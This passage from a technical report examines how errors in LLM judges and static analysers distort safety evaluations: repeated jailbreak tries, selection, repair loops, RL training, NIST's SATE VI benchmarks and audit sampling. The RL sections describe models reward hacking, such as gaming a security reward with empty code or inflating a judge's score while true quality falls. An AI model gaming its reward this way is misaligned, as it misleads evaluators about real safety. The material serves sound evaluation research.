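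| Chance of at least one false alarm | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| False-alarm rate 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| False-alarm rate 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If Best-of-N makes its maximum of 10,000 tries on each request, even a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce a false success on most requests.

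False alarms that accumulate over repeated tries can hide a safety measure's effect. Suppose an attack with 100 tries really succeeds on 20% of requests, and a new defence stops it completely. If the analyser has a 1% false-alarm rate on each try, the reported success rate falls only from 71% to 63%, so a perfect defence looks like a slight improvement.

A change in the judge's errors can also make a safety measure look effective when it has prevented no harm. Suppose a measure makes harmless replies plainer, and the judge's false-alarm rate drops from 1% to 0.1%. The reported chance of at least one successful attack in 100 tries then falls from 63% to 10%, even if no reply was ever harmful.

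These figures assume that false alarms are spread evenly over requests. A judge may instead make repeated mistakes on a few confusingly worded requests and hardly any on the rest. Extra tries then add fewer false successes, so the table is close to the worst case. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies per request before concluding that an attack worked. This helps, but less so if the judge repeats its mistake on the same request.

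The evidence is mixed on whether attacks that use a judge's verdicts to improve their prompts exploit the judge more as they run. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human ratings of harm stayed largely flat as the attacks progressed, which suggests that the later steps achieved little. But the judges' scores did not rise consistently either, though they should have if the attacks were getting better at fooling the judges.

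Developers can also select in the opposite direction, by generating programs until an analyser passes one. Suppose CodeQL has the error rates from Firouzi and Ghafari's study (sensitivity 34%, false-alarm rate 11%) and 40% of the programs a model generates are vulnerable. Out of 100 programs, CodeQL would pass an average of 26.4 of the 40 vulnerable ones and 53.4 of the 60 safe ones, so 33% of the programs it passes would be vulnerable. Selection would therefore lower the reported vulnerability rate from 20% to zero, but the true rate only from 40% to 33%. CodeQL's sensitivity on the programs the developer keeps is zero by construction, because the developer keeps only programs that CodeQL passed.

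The true improvement can even be zero. If the model always writes vulnerable code on 40% of the tasks and always writes safe code on the others, repeated sampling removes every flag without removing any vulnerabilities.

### Repair and training against an automatic score

Selection keeps or discards finished outputs, while repair loops and training also change what the model writes next. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared four sources of feedback in a repair loop. GPT-5.4-mini wrote programs for CWEval, a benchmark of 119 tasks with tests of function and security, and revised them for up to five rounds. Neither the model nor the feedback tools had access to the benchmark's tests.

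| Source of feedback | Gain in programs the source rates secure | Gain in programs that pass the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| LLM judge reading the code | +16.0 points | 0 |
| Tests written by a language model | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |

FALCON, the researchers' own system, uses a model to write attack scripts that don't state the expected result. It runs the scripts against the program, and a verifier checks the record of what the program did for a security violation. FALCON's verdicts overstated the gain by 8 points, but most of the gain was real.

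The LLM judge approved 19 more programs after the loop than before it, but the number that passed the hidden tests did not change. CodeQL reported a small gain, and the hidden tests showed a gain of about the same size. The tools' initial accuracy does not explain the difference, since the error rates Le and colleagues measured on CWEval code give a J of 0.16 for CodeQL and 0.22 for GPT-5.2 reading source code. One possible reason is that GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged half of the secure cases, against 18% for CodeQL, so a model can resolve many of its false alarms without fixing anything. However, CodeQL's gain on the hidden tests was only eight programs in a single run, so the comparison needs repeating.

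Reinforcement learning applies similar pressure for longer. The model's outputs are scored automatically, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an LLM judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise, and defines reward hacking as growth in the bias component during training. When reward hacking occurs, comparing the model before and after training with the same judge produces differential error, because the bias is larger in the second measurement.

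Two studies of general training, neither focused on safety, show the effect by adding a stronger judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), small judges with 1.7 billion parameters supplied the reward, and gpt-oss-120b scored the trained models separately. When the small judges graded without reasoning first, the training score rose very high while the gpt-oss-120b score fell very low. Small judges that reasoned first gave better peak results, but the gpt-oss-120b scores still fell as training continued. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same prompts and rubrics for the training judge and a panel of stronger judges, so any gap between their scores came from the choice of judge. The panel also makes mistakes, and the paper treats it as a reference rather than ground truth.

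For code security, Le and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on rewards that combined functional tests with a security score. They then measured how often the models' code passed held-out tests of both function and security.

| Source of the security score | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser (REAL) | 38.8% | 57.1% |
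| Model trained to rate code security (SecCodePRM) | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM averaged | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |

Every training score rose throughout, but the smaller model's held-out results under REAL and SecCodePRM rose at first and then fell. Averaging the two scores did not help, which is consistent with tools being able to share weaknesses. Averaging either one with FALCON did better than FALCON alone, reaching 52% to 57% for the smaller model and 71% to 77% for the larger. So the weaker scores still provided some useful information once a check based on running the code limited how far the model could exploit them.

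Training with an imperfect reward can produce gains that an independent check confirms. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three models with SecCoderX, whose reward comes from a language model that looks for a specified weakness. They compared it with SafeCoder and ProSec, which train on fixed sets of examples. They scored all three methods on CyberSecEval, which uses a static analyser, and on CWEval, which runs tests.

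| Share of code rated safe | CyberSecEval | CWEval |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 64.5% | 23.5% |
| with ProSec | 77.0% | 16.0% |
| with SafeCoder | 79.1% | 21.0% |
| with SecCoderX | 73.6% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 62.4% | 32.8% |
| with ProSec | 71.7% | 14.6% |
| with SafeCoder | 70.2% | 18.6% |
| with SecCoderX | 68.7% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.5% | 33.6% |
| with ProSec | 69.3% | 27.4% |
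| with SafeCoder | 67.9% | 19.5% |
| with SecCoderX | 69.4% | 38.7% |

On every model, ProSec and SafeCoder raised the analyser's safety rate but lowered the test-based rate. Broken code explains part of this difference, because static analysers often pass it but it seldom passes CWEval's tests. SecCoderX raised both rates on all three models, although its CWEval gain on CodeLlama was a single task.

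SecCoderX managed this with an inaccurate reward model. On four collections of labelled code, it caught 81% of the vulnerable samples on average, but about 41% of its flags were wrong. To stop the model being trained from gaming the reward with empty code, which would always count as safe, Wu and colleagues penalised programs much shorter than the one the untrained model wrote for the same task and favoured those with a similar structure. Removing the length term lowered the average safety rate by 5.7 points, almost as much as removing the vulnerability score itself (6.0 points).

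Shi and Zhang's own method, RESCUE, avoids the feedback problem by giving the model security guidelines and examples of repaired code instead of analyser comments on its output. It raised the share of code that passed both CodeQL and functional tests by 2.5 to 13.6 points on all six models. They also report gains on CWEval, which they say show that the improvement is not an artefact of static analysis.

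## How benchmarks for static analysers measure tool error

Most of the error rates so far come from researchers who ran a tool on model-written code and then had people check its results. Testers of static analysers usually start instead with code whose flaws they already know, then run the tool and count what it finds. NIST, the US standards institute, has run such exercises since 2008 as the Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE).

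*SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023) describes the sixth exercise and names three properties that a test set needs. *Relevance* means the test code resembles real software. *Ground truth* means the testers know the bugs well enough to tell whether a tool found them. *Statistical significance* means the test set has enough comparable bugs to support a conclusion. Each readily available source of test code has only two of these properties.

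| Source of test code | Relevant | Truth known | Enough cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production software | yes | no | yes |
| Publicly reported vulnerabilities | yes | yes | no |
| Synthetic programs | no | yes | yes |

### Synthetic suites

The largest synthetic suite in NIST's public collection is Juliet, which the US National Security Agency wrote. Its first version had about 60,000 small programs covering 177 types of weakness. A Juliet case pairs a "bad" function with a "good" one that is identical except that it lacks the weakness. This invented pair is in the same style:

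```c
void bad()  { char buf[10]; strcpy(buf, "this text is too long"); }
void good() { char buf[50]; strcpy(buf, "this text is too long"); }
```

The text needs 22 bytes, so it overflows the first buffer and fits in the second. A rule that flags every `strcpy` would flag both functions. Over a suite of such pairs, it would have a sensitivity of 100% and a precision of 50%, but its J would be 0.

Precision falls as flaws become rarer, and they are much rarer in real code than in a balanced suite. *An Extensive Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools* (2024) ran eight tools on 183,769 Juliet cases and concluded that they excel in precision but fall short in recall, with more misses than false alarms. The same tool can support this conclusion on a balanced suite and the opposite one on code where flaws are rare. Suppose a tool detects 30% of flawed functions and flags 5% of safe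 ones. On 100 flawed and 100 safe functions, it makes 70 misses and 5 false alarms, and its precision is 86%. On 10,000 functions of which 100 are flawed, it still makes 70 misses but raises 495 false alarms, and its precision is 6%.

Juliet's labels also contain mistakes. NIST tested Frama-C, a tool that aims to warn about every bug of the kinds it covers, on the suite's C programs. Apart from some cases NIST excused, Frama-C warned at all 18,826 flawed places, although it may also warn about safe ones. Its warnings exposed 38 programs whose "good" function was wrong, and the whole exercise revealed thousands of errors in Juliet's list of known flaws.

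The OWASP Benchmark, from a web-security non-profit, consists of about 2,740 small Java web programs. It scores a tool by J, the true-positive rate minus the false-alarm rate, so the score is suitable for comparing safety rates. However, Pellew and Raza (2026) point out in *RealVuln* that the programs in both suites are so short and self-contained that a pattern matcher can do well without following data from one file to another.

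### Known vulnerabilities and their fixes

Benchmarks built from real vulnerabilities avoid that problem. The public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list gives each reported vulnerability a number, and testers can trace many entries to the code change that fixed the vulnerability. They can then run a tool on the code from before and after the fix. The tool should warn about the vulnerability only in the earlier version.

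A single program seldom has enough known vulnerabilities to measure a tool's detection rate precisely. Delaitre's team searched the bug tracker of Wireshark, a large program that records and decodes network traffic, and found 49 usable vulnerabilities in version 1.2.0. The best tool in the exercise found nine of them, or 18%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 31%.

Pooling many programs gives more cases but introduces labelling errors, because programmers often change unrelated code while fixing a vulnerability. Pellew and Raza cite work that found that over 40% of the entries in existing automatically built datasets were mislabelled. A patch may also fix only part of the problem, so a correct warning about the "fixed" version is counted as a false alarm. Feiglin and Dar (2026) add in *SASTBENCH* that fixed code is unrepresentative of safe code, because the fix may be conspicuous and can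 hint at the answer in a way that ordinary harmless code does not.

### Injected bugs

Bug injection plants many known bugs in a real program to get all three properties at once, but it is hard to make the bugs realistic.

STONESOUP, a US intelligence research programme, inserted faulty snippets into 16 open-source programs to make 7,770 test cases. The snippets were unrelated to the rest of the program, so they did not resemble programmers' mistakes. EvilCoder uses static analysis to find places where user input reaches a dangerous function, then weakens or removes the check in between. Using static analysis to place the bugs may bias a test of static analysers, and EvilCoder supplies no input that triggers them, so some may not be real. LAVA runs the program to find input bytes that have been read but don't affect control flow, then uses them to trigger a memory error at a later point.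 It can plant thousands of bugs in minutes, each with a triggering input, but the data then moves through the program somewhat unnaturally.

For SATE VI, NIST's analysts planted 26 bugs in Wireshark, using a search tool to suggest suitable places. They also used an automatic bug injector from GrammaTech on the database engine SQLite. To catch *shadowing*, where one bug always crashes the program before execution can reach another, they reran the triggering inputs for the earlier bugs after each insertion and removed bugs that interfered with each other.

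### How SATE VI scored the tools

Fifteen tools took part in the main track, eleven on C code and seven on Java. NIST replaced their names with letters and asked readers not to use the results to choose a tool. The tools ran in 2018 and 2019, so the figures for individual products are old, but the scoring method is still worth copying.

For each bug, the analysts recorded the chain of steps that leads to it. They then compared each tool's warnings with that chain and gave one of five ratings.

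| Rating | What the tool reported | Counts as a find |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | Nothing relevant | no |
| Hint | Something that could indirectly lead a reviewer to the bug | no |
| Partial | A related warning on one key step | yes |
| Alternate | The same bug on a different branch of the code | yes |
| Match | The full chain of steps | yes |

Recall here is per-bug sensitivity, the share of bugs that the tool finds. The *discrimination rate* is stricter because it counts a find only if the tool does not also flag the same place in the fixed version.

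The discrimination rate matters because ranking tools by recall alone can favour one that also flags fixed code. Such a ranking would have put Tool P first on DSpace, a Java system for storing documents. DSpace had 30 cross-site scripting bugs, which let an attacker's text run as code in another visitor's browser. Tool P found all 30 but also flagged 26 of the fixes, so its recall was 100% and its discrimination rate was 13%. Tool O found 26 and flagged none of their fixes, so it scored 87% on both measures.

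The discrimination rate is closely related to J. Let *a* be the share of pairs in which a tool flags both versions, *b* the share in which it flags only the buggy one, and *c* the share in which it flags only the fixed one. Then

s = a + b, f = a + c, J = b − c

and the discrimination rate is b. So J on the pairs can't be higher than the discrimination rate, and the two are equal if the tool never flags a fix without also flagging the bug. For Tool P, J is 0.13. The discrimination rate has one defect that J lacks, which is that guessing earns credit. A tool that flags each version by tossing a coin would discriminate in 25% of pairs, though its J is 0. Harm judges can be tested on pairs in the same way, with a harmful reply and a harmless edit of it.

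The measure also depends on a fair choice of fixes. In Sakai, a learning platform, the analysts planted SQL injections by replacing a safe library call with an unsafe one. The fixed version kept the safe call, so a tool could tell the versions apart by the function's name without analysing the input. Average discrimination on Sakai was 55%, against recall of 58%, and Delaitre and colleagues treat the result as inconclusive. In SQLite, 14 of the fixes made the dangerous code unreachable, and some tools skip such code.

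### Injected and existing bugs in Wireshark

Three of the eleven C tools found none of Wireshark's 75 bugs. The other eight averaged 16% recall and a 14% discrimination rate, but their results differed greatly between the two kinds of bug.

| Tool | Recall, 49 existing bugs | Recall, 26 injected bugs | Discrimination, existing | Discrimination, injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 18% | 31% | 14% | 31% |
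| B | 16% | 19% | 12% | 15% |
| K | 10% | 12% | 6% | 12% |
| D | 10% | 31% | 4% | 19% |
| E | 6% | 35% | 6% | 35% |
| H | 6% | 35% | 6% | 35% |
| F | 2% | 42% | 2% | 42% |
| G | 0% | 31% | 0% | 31% |
| Average | 9% | 29% | 6% | 27% |

Average recall was more than three times as high on injected bugs as on existing ones, so recall on injected bugs is closer to an upper limit on recall for real bugs than to an estimate of it. The tools also ranked differently on the two sets. Tool F ranked first on injected bugs but found only one of the 49 existing ones, while Tool K ranked last on injected bugs and tied for third on existing ones.

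The tools were also better at telling buggy code from fixed code when the bugs were injected. The percentages correspond to 34 finds among the existing bugs across the eight tools, and in nine of those the tool also flagged the fixed code. Among the injected bugs, the tools did so in 4 of 61 finds.

The gap would have been wider without nine of the injected bugs, which were not a fair test. To make them, the analysts took a valid memory address and added ten times the length of the data to it, which pushes the address far out of range. That is a real bug, but a static analyser can hardly tell such an address from a valid one in a program with memory management as intricate as Wireshark's. Delaitre and colleagues advise against using this kind of bug again. Without those nine, average recall on injected bugs would be about 45%.

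### Complexity

NIST attributes the gap to the injected bugs being simpler. The analysts rated each bug's complexity by how hard it is for a static analyser to reason about. Bugs contained in one function were usually rated low, bugs that span several functions were rated medium or higher, and the "extreme" rating covered cases that no analysis can settle in general.

| Complexity | Existing bugs | Injected bugs | Average recall of the eight tools |
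|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 10 | 50% |
| Medium | 29 | 4 | 9% |
| High | 12 | 2 | 6% |
| Extreme | 2 | 10 | 1% |

Complexity explains only part of the 20-point gap in recall between injected and existing bugs. If recall depended only on complexity, average recall given the mix of bugs would be about 13% on the existing bugs and 21% on the injected ones, a gap of 8 or 9 points. The injected bugs must also have been easier in some way that the complexity ratings did not capture.

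Because sensitivity drops from 50% for low-complexity vulnerabilities to 9% for medium-complexity ones, measurements made with such a tool can overstate a safety improvement. Suppose that half the vulnerabilities in a model's code are low in complexity and half are medium, and that a safety measure removes all the low-complexity ones. The number of vulnerabilities falls by half, but the number that an average tool from this exercise finds falls by about 85%. The tool's overall sensitivity has dropped from 29% to 9% because only the vulnerabilities that are harder to detect remain.

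The same pattern appeared in a set of deliberately buggy programs that contractors wrote for a US military hacking competition. Average recall was 17% on low-complexity bugs, 4% on medium-complexity ones and 1% on high-complexity ones.

### Overlap between tools

SATE VI also measured how much the tools' findings overlap. The overlap of one tool over another is the share of the second tool's bugs that the first also found. In Wireshark, Tool C found 17 bugs and Tool H found 12, with 8 in common. Tool C's overlap over Tool H is therefore 67% (8 of 12), and Tool H's overlap over Tool C is 47% (8 of 17).

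Delaitre and colleagues therefore advise combining tools with low overlap to find more bugs. They add that tools with high overlap can be used to confirm each other's findings if they work independently, just as a smoke detector and a temperature sensor together are better evidence of a fire than either alone.

The second piece of advice needs care because different tools often find the same bugs. Tools C and H shared eight bugs, but would have shared only about three if their finds were statistically independent. Some bugs are easy, and most tools find them. Tools E, F and H also found every bug that Tool G found. Agreement between tools therefore partly shows that a bug is simple, and when several tools report nothing, that is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

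Overlap is also measured only on real bugs, so it doesn't show whether two tools raise the same false alarms. An evaluator needs to know this before treating a flag from both tools as confirmation. In Firouzi and Ghafari's data, where people had labelled the safe programs too, requiring both CodeQL and Semgrep to flag a program raised precision but hardly changed J.

### Synthetic and real Python code

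SATE VI compared planted and existing bugs in the same programs. *An Empirical Study on Static Application Security Testing SAST Tools for Python* (2026) similarly compared synthetic programs with real projects, using eight tools chosen from 117. The synthetic set has 120 vulnerable programs of at least 80 lines each, written by the language model DeepSeek-V3, and 120 manually fixed versions. The real set has 108 CVEs, 98 with a patched version, from 62 projects.

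Yao, Gu and Yan (2026) report results in *PyFlow* for the eight tools on both sets and for their own rival tool. The values of J below are calculated from their precision and recall figures.

| Tool | Recall, synthetic | J, synthetic | Recall, real | J, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk | 70.5% | 0.64 | 11.9% | 0.09 |
| Semgrep | 65.8% | 0.53 | 40.7% | 0.17 |
| Bearer | 59.2% | 0.37 | 35.2% | 0.12 |
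| Dlint | 49.2% | 0.49 | 26.9% | 0.16 |
| CodeQL | 40.8% | 0.33 | 31.8% | 0.18 |
| Bandit | 40.0% | 0.23 | 27.8% | 0.07 |
| DevSkim | 8.3% | 0.08 | 13.0% | 0.10 |
| Pysa | 2.5% | 0.01 | 0.0% | 0.00 |

Snyk drops from first place on synthetic code to near the bottom on real code. CodeQL, which was in the middle on synthetic code, has the highest J on real code, though its lead over Semgrep is too small to mean much. DevSkim is the only tool that does better on the real projects than on synthetic code, and it finds very little on either set.

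A language model wrote the synthetic set, but results on it may not carry over to other model-written code. Each of its programs contains one deliberate vulnerability of a known type, and the flaws that a model introduces by accident may be less obvious. On the self-revised GPT-4o programs that Firouzi and Ghafari checked, Semgrep and CodeQL each had a J of just over 0.2, much closer to the figures for real projects than to those for the synthetic set.

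### Warnings that nobody has labelled

A real program can contain bugs that are missing from the tester's list. The benchmarks count a tool's warnings about these bugs in different ways.

SATE VI assessed only warnings connected to a known bug. This avoids penalising a tool for correctly reporting a bug that was not already known, but it also means that SATE VI does not measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary code. The only false alarms it counts are warnings on fixed versions of known bugs.

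RealVuln consists of 26 Python web applications that their developers made vulnerable on purpose, mostly for teaching. Pellew and Raza labelled 676 vulnerabilities in them by hand, along with 120 traps. A trap is code that looks dangerous but is safe, such as a login function that passes user input to a database library that handles it safely. Anything a scanner reports that matches no label counts as a false alarm.

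These unmatched reports can far outnumber the traps. The scanner with the highest recall, Kolega.Dev, caught 81% of the vulnerabilities with a precision of 39%, which means about 547 correct reports and 863 false alarms. At most 120 of those false alarms can be traps, so at least 86% are on unlabelled code. Pellew and Raza labelled strictly, for example by marking an interface without authentication as vulnerable even where the teaching application omitted authentication by design. This makes unlabelled real bugs less likely but doesn't rule them out.

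SastBench's labels rely on the same assumption. The benchmark tests whether AI agents can *triage* warnings, or sort real problems from false alarms. Its 299 real problems are CVEs, and its 2,438 false alarms are Semgrep findings from the same projects. Feiglin and Dar presume a finding is false if it lies outside any function with a known vulnerability and differs in type from the CVE.

Some of the presumed false alarms are probably real. Feiglin and Dar cite estimates that 8% to 30% of static analysers' warnings concern real security problems. The best agent in their tests, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 58% of the CVEs, and 17% of the warnings it called real were CVEs. If 8% of the presumed false alarms were real and the agent recognised them as often as it did the CVEs, its precision would be 28% rather than 17%. The filtering may well have brought the share of real problems below 8%,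 and when Feiglin and Dar looked at a handful of cases that every model got wrong, the labels were right. Checking a random sample of the presumed false alarms would give a better estimate of the error.

### The matching rule

Before crediting a tool with finding a known bug, a tester has to decide whether its warning refers to that bug. SATE VI's published ratings show how much this decision affects recall. Here is the recall of six tools on Wireshark under NIST's rule, under a stricter rule that accepts only the full chain of steps, and under a looser one that also accepts hints.

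| Tool | Full chain only | NIST's rule | Hints accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 15% | 23% | 27% |
| D | 11% | 17% | 33% |
| B | 3% | 17% | 25% |
| E | 12% | 16% | 17% |
| H | 12% | 16% | 17% |
| F | 1% | 16% | 19% |

Tool F is level with Tools E and H under NIST's rule but falls almost to zero under the strict rule. Tool D moves into first place if hints count.

NIST's analysts made these judgements by hand. RealVuln uses a mechanical rule, which counts a report as correct only if it gives the right file, a CWE type from an accepted list, and a line within ten lines of the labelled code. The rule is quick to apply and anyone can repeat it. But if a scanner finds a real vulnerability and reports it 15 lines away, where the bad input enters, the benchmark records both a false alarm and a miss. Pellew and Raza reduce this problem by letting a scanner list alternative locations for one finding.

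Evaluations of model-written code often apply no matching rule and count a program as insecure if the tool flags anything in it. If the tool misses a flaw on line 10 but raises a false alarm on line 50, the program is still correctly classified as insecure, so sensitivity per program can be higher than recall per bug. False alarms also add up within a program, as they do over repeated attacks. If each safe program has 20 places where a false alarm could occur, with an independent 1% chance at each, the tool will flag about 18% of safe programs. Error rates from a benchmark that counts individual bugs therefore can't be used directly in an equation for the share of programs flagged.

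### The choice of score

Pellew and Raza reject J because it gives a missed vulnerability and a false alarm equal weight, while in practice a miss can lead to a breach and a false alarm costs an analyst a few minutes. They rank scanners by F3, a combination of precision P and recall R that favours recall:

F₃ = 10PR / (9P + R)

The benchmark's creators disclose that their own company makes Kolega.Dev. The tool's rank depends on the score used. It leads on F3 with 73.0 out of 100, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 51.7. On F1, which weights precision and recall equally, Claude leads with 60.9 and Kolega.Dev is sixth with 52.4. The traditional static analysers do badly on both scores. Semgrep's recall is 17.5% and SonarQube's is 6.5%, against about 50% for Claude.

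The argument for F3 is reasonable for a company that wants to secure a product, but it does not apply to measuring whether a model's code has become safer. Suppose one tool flags 90% of vulnerable programs and 70% of safe ones, while another flags 50% and 5%. On a set with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe programs, F3 is 85 for the first tool and 52 for the second, but their J values are 0.20 and 0.45. If these error rates stayed the same, a real improvement in the model's code would reduce the share of programs flagged by more than twice as much with the second tool.

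RealVuln's published scores can't be used to calculate J for ordinary code, because the calculation needs the number of safe places a scanner could have flagged, and the benchmark counts only those at its traps. Precision can't be used instead, because the benchmark's applications have about one vulnerability for every 30 lines, far more than ordinary code.

### Tuning and shortcuts

Once a test set is public, tool developers can adjust their rules until the tool passes it. Some of these changes make the tool better, and several tool makers told NIST that they had used SATE results to improve their products. But a rule written for one test case may not find similar bugs elsewhere, and such rules can pass a test set more easily when its bugs follow a few patterns. A participant in the SATE VI workshop noted that the 30 bugs in SQLite came from five templates. A tool that recognises one template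 can find every bug made from it, so the 30 bugs amount to far fewer than 30 independent tests.

Language models can pass a test by remembering it. RealVuln's applications are public, and Pellew and Raza think some or all of them were probably in the training data of the models they tested. They argue that the traps help, since remembering that a file is vulnerable doesn't reveal which lines in it are safe. But the traps offer little protection if the training data included a published walkthrough that names the vulnerable lines. SastBench deals with the problem by using only CVEs reported after February 2025, which is later than the training data of every model in its tests. This cutoff can move forward as new models appear.

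Another weakness of SastBench is that its two classes come from different sources, so a program might learn to tell a CVE from a Semgrep finding by superficial features without judging whether the code is dangerous. Feiglin and Dar tested for this by training simple classifiers on a numerical summary of each entry and scoring them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. The best classifier scored 0.26 on projects it had not seen, and Feiglin and Dar conclude that such shortcuts have only limited success.

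Yet the best agent, which could read the whole codebase, scored 0.148. The comparison is not quite fair, because the classifier had trained on three-quarters of the data and the agents on none of it. The classifier may also have learned some real signs of danger. Even so, an agent could beat every result in the published ranking by learning what Semgrep's findings look like.

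## Checking the tool: samples, labels and reference standards

A tool's error rates on a benchmark may not hold in a safety evaluation, even if the tasks are the same. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 145 programming tasks from known vulnerabilities in open-source projects, each with an attack that exploits the original flaw. On the projects' own code, their static analysis queries missed 17% of the vulnerable versions and flagged 13% of the repaired ones, for a J of 0.70. On 28,984 working programs that language models wrote for the same tasks, the queries missed 40% of the programs that the attack broke and flagged 27% of the others, for a J of 0.33. An evaluator relying on the first set of error rates would expect a true fall of ten percentage points in the share of vulnerable programs to appear as seven, but with the second set it would appear as about three.

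*CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) found that an analyser may not reproduce its own earlier results. CyberSecEval includes 1,916 code samples listed as vulnerable, but its analyser flagged only 562 of them when run again, because it handles incomplete snippets poorly.

### Sampling the evaluation's own outputs

A more reliable approach is to audit the evaluation itself by drawing a random sample of the outputs the analyser scored and having reviewers label them without seeing the analyser's verdicts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses this design, with a small random set labelled by both experts and the judge and a much larger set labelled only by the judge.

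Each system in a comparison needs its own sample, because error rates may differ between systems and a pooled sample gives only their average. Published audits often lack these separate samples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* pooled responses from models with different training, and neither Firouzi and Ghafari nor Dai and colleagues labelled code that the same model produced before the security measure. Crayton came closer, with separate ratings for each of four prompts, but his reference rater was a language model. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates on one agent cannot in general be assumed to hold for another, and describes a protocol based on random audits. The protocol is still a proposal, and the paper lists a trial on real agent evaluations as the next step.

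A random sample may contain few examples of a rare but serious weakness. Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the outputs into groups and drawing a set number from each. The evaluator then weights each group's results by its share of all outputs. Some published work does a version of this. Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 completions per programming language, and Yu and colleagues spread a set of extra attacks across families of weakness.

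Strata also help explain why a tool's sensitivity has changed. As in the earlier example based on SATE VI, a safety measure that removes mainly easily detected flaws lowers the tool's overall sensitivity, even if the tool still detects each kind of flaw at the same rate. An evaluator with a separate sensitivity figure for each kind can adjust for the new mix.

Benchmarks for static analysers offer two further checks, though for harm judges these are proposals rather than common practice. The first is the matched pair, as in SATE VI. A reviewer takes an unsafe output and makes the smallest change that removes the danger, for example by deleting the working steps from a harmful reply but keeping its topic and tone. A good analyser flags only the original. The second is a set of harmless look-alikes, such as crime stories that contain no usable method. Both checks show what triggers a tool's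 verdicts, but the evaluator has chosen or made the examples, so error rates on these examples shouldn't replace those from the random sample.

### Labelling only the flagged outputs

Reviewers can save time by checking only flagged outputs, as the labellers did in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. This measures the tool's precision but can't reveal outputs it should have flagged but didn't.

Suppose an analyser flags 200 of 1,000 outputs, and reviewers find that 130 of the 200 are unsafe. If the evaluator treats the other 800 as safe, the estimated unsafe rate is 13%. But suppose the reviewers also label a random 100 of the 800 unflagged outputs and find 10 unsafe. That suggests about 80 of the 800 are unsafe.

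| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Labelled | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Unsafe among those labelled | 130 | 10 | 140 |
| Estimated unsafe | 130 | 80 | 210 |

The unsafe rate is therefore about 21%, and the tool's sensitivity is 130 out of 210, or 62%. Calculating sensitivity from the labelled outputs alone would give 130 out of 140, or 93%, which is too high because the sample includes every flagged output but only one in eight of the rest.

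Medical researchers call this partial-verification bias. It arises when doctors send most patients with a positive test for a definitive examination, but few of those with a negative one. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. Let p be the reported rate, v₁ the share of labelled flagged outputs that are unsafe, and v₀ the same share for unflagged outputs. Then

s = p·v₁ / (p·v₁ + (1 − p)·v₀)

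f = p(1 − v₁) / (p(1 − v₁) + (1 − p)(1 − v₀))

In the example, s = 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.08) = 62% and f = 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.72) = 9%. The correction assumes that, within both the flagged and the unflagged outputs, each safe output has the same chance of being chosen for labelling as each unsafe one. It fails if reviewers choose the outputs that look suspicious.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged outputs. With 10 unsafe outputs in a sample of 100 unflagged ones, the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 18%, so the tool could have missed anywhere from 39 to 141 unsafe outputs, and its sensitivity could be anywhere from 48% to 77%. The evaluator would do better to split the same 300 labels into 85 flagged and 215 unflagged outputs, which would cut the margin of error on the number of unsafe outputs by more than a quarter.

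An analyser can miss far more insecure samples than it flags. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an early benchmark, SecurityEval, whose creators looked for particular weaknesses in code from GitHub Copilot. CodeQL found them in 18% of samples and manual inspection in 74%. Even if all of CodeQL's flags were correct, it caught only about a quarter of the insecure samples, and a review of its flags would have missed the rest.

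### How many labels an audit needs

To estimate a sensitivity s to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about

n = 1.96² · s(1 − s) / d²

unsafe outputs. For a tool like CodeQL in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, with s near 0.34, a margin of 5 points requires 3.84 × 0.34 × 0.66 / 0.0025, or about 345. These must be unsafe outputs, and the evaluator doesn't know in advance which ones they are. If 10% of outputs are unsafe, a simple random sample must contain about 3,450 outputs to include 345 unsafe ones. If a safety measure then reduces the unsafe rate to 2%, the second audit needs about 17,250.

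The false-alarm rate is much easier to estimate because most outputs are safe. About 3,100 of the 3,450 labelled outputs would be safe, enough to estimate a rate near 0.11 to within about one percentage point. This precision helps because small changes in the false-alarm rate can distort results most when unsafe outputs are rare.

Comparing two systems takes even more labels. With 345 unsafe outputs from each, the difference between two sensitivities near 0.34 has a margin of error of about 7 points. In the earlier example, where the true rate fell from 40% to 30%, a 7.7-point rise in CodeQL's sensitivity was enough to hide the whole improvement. An audit of this size would only just detect a rise that large.

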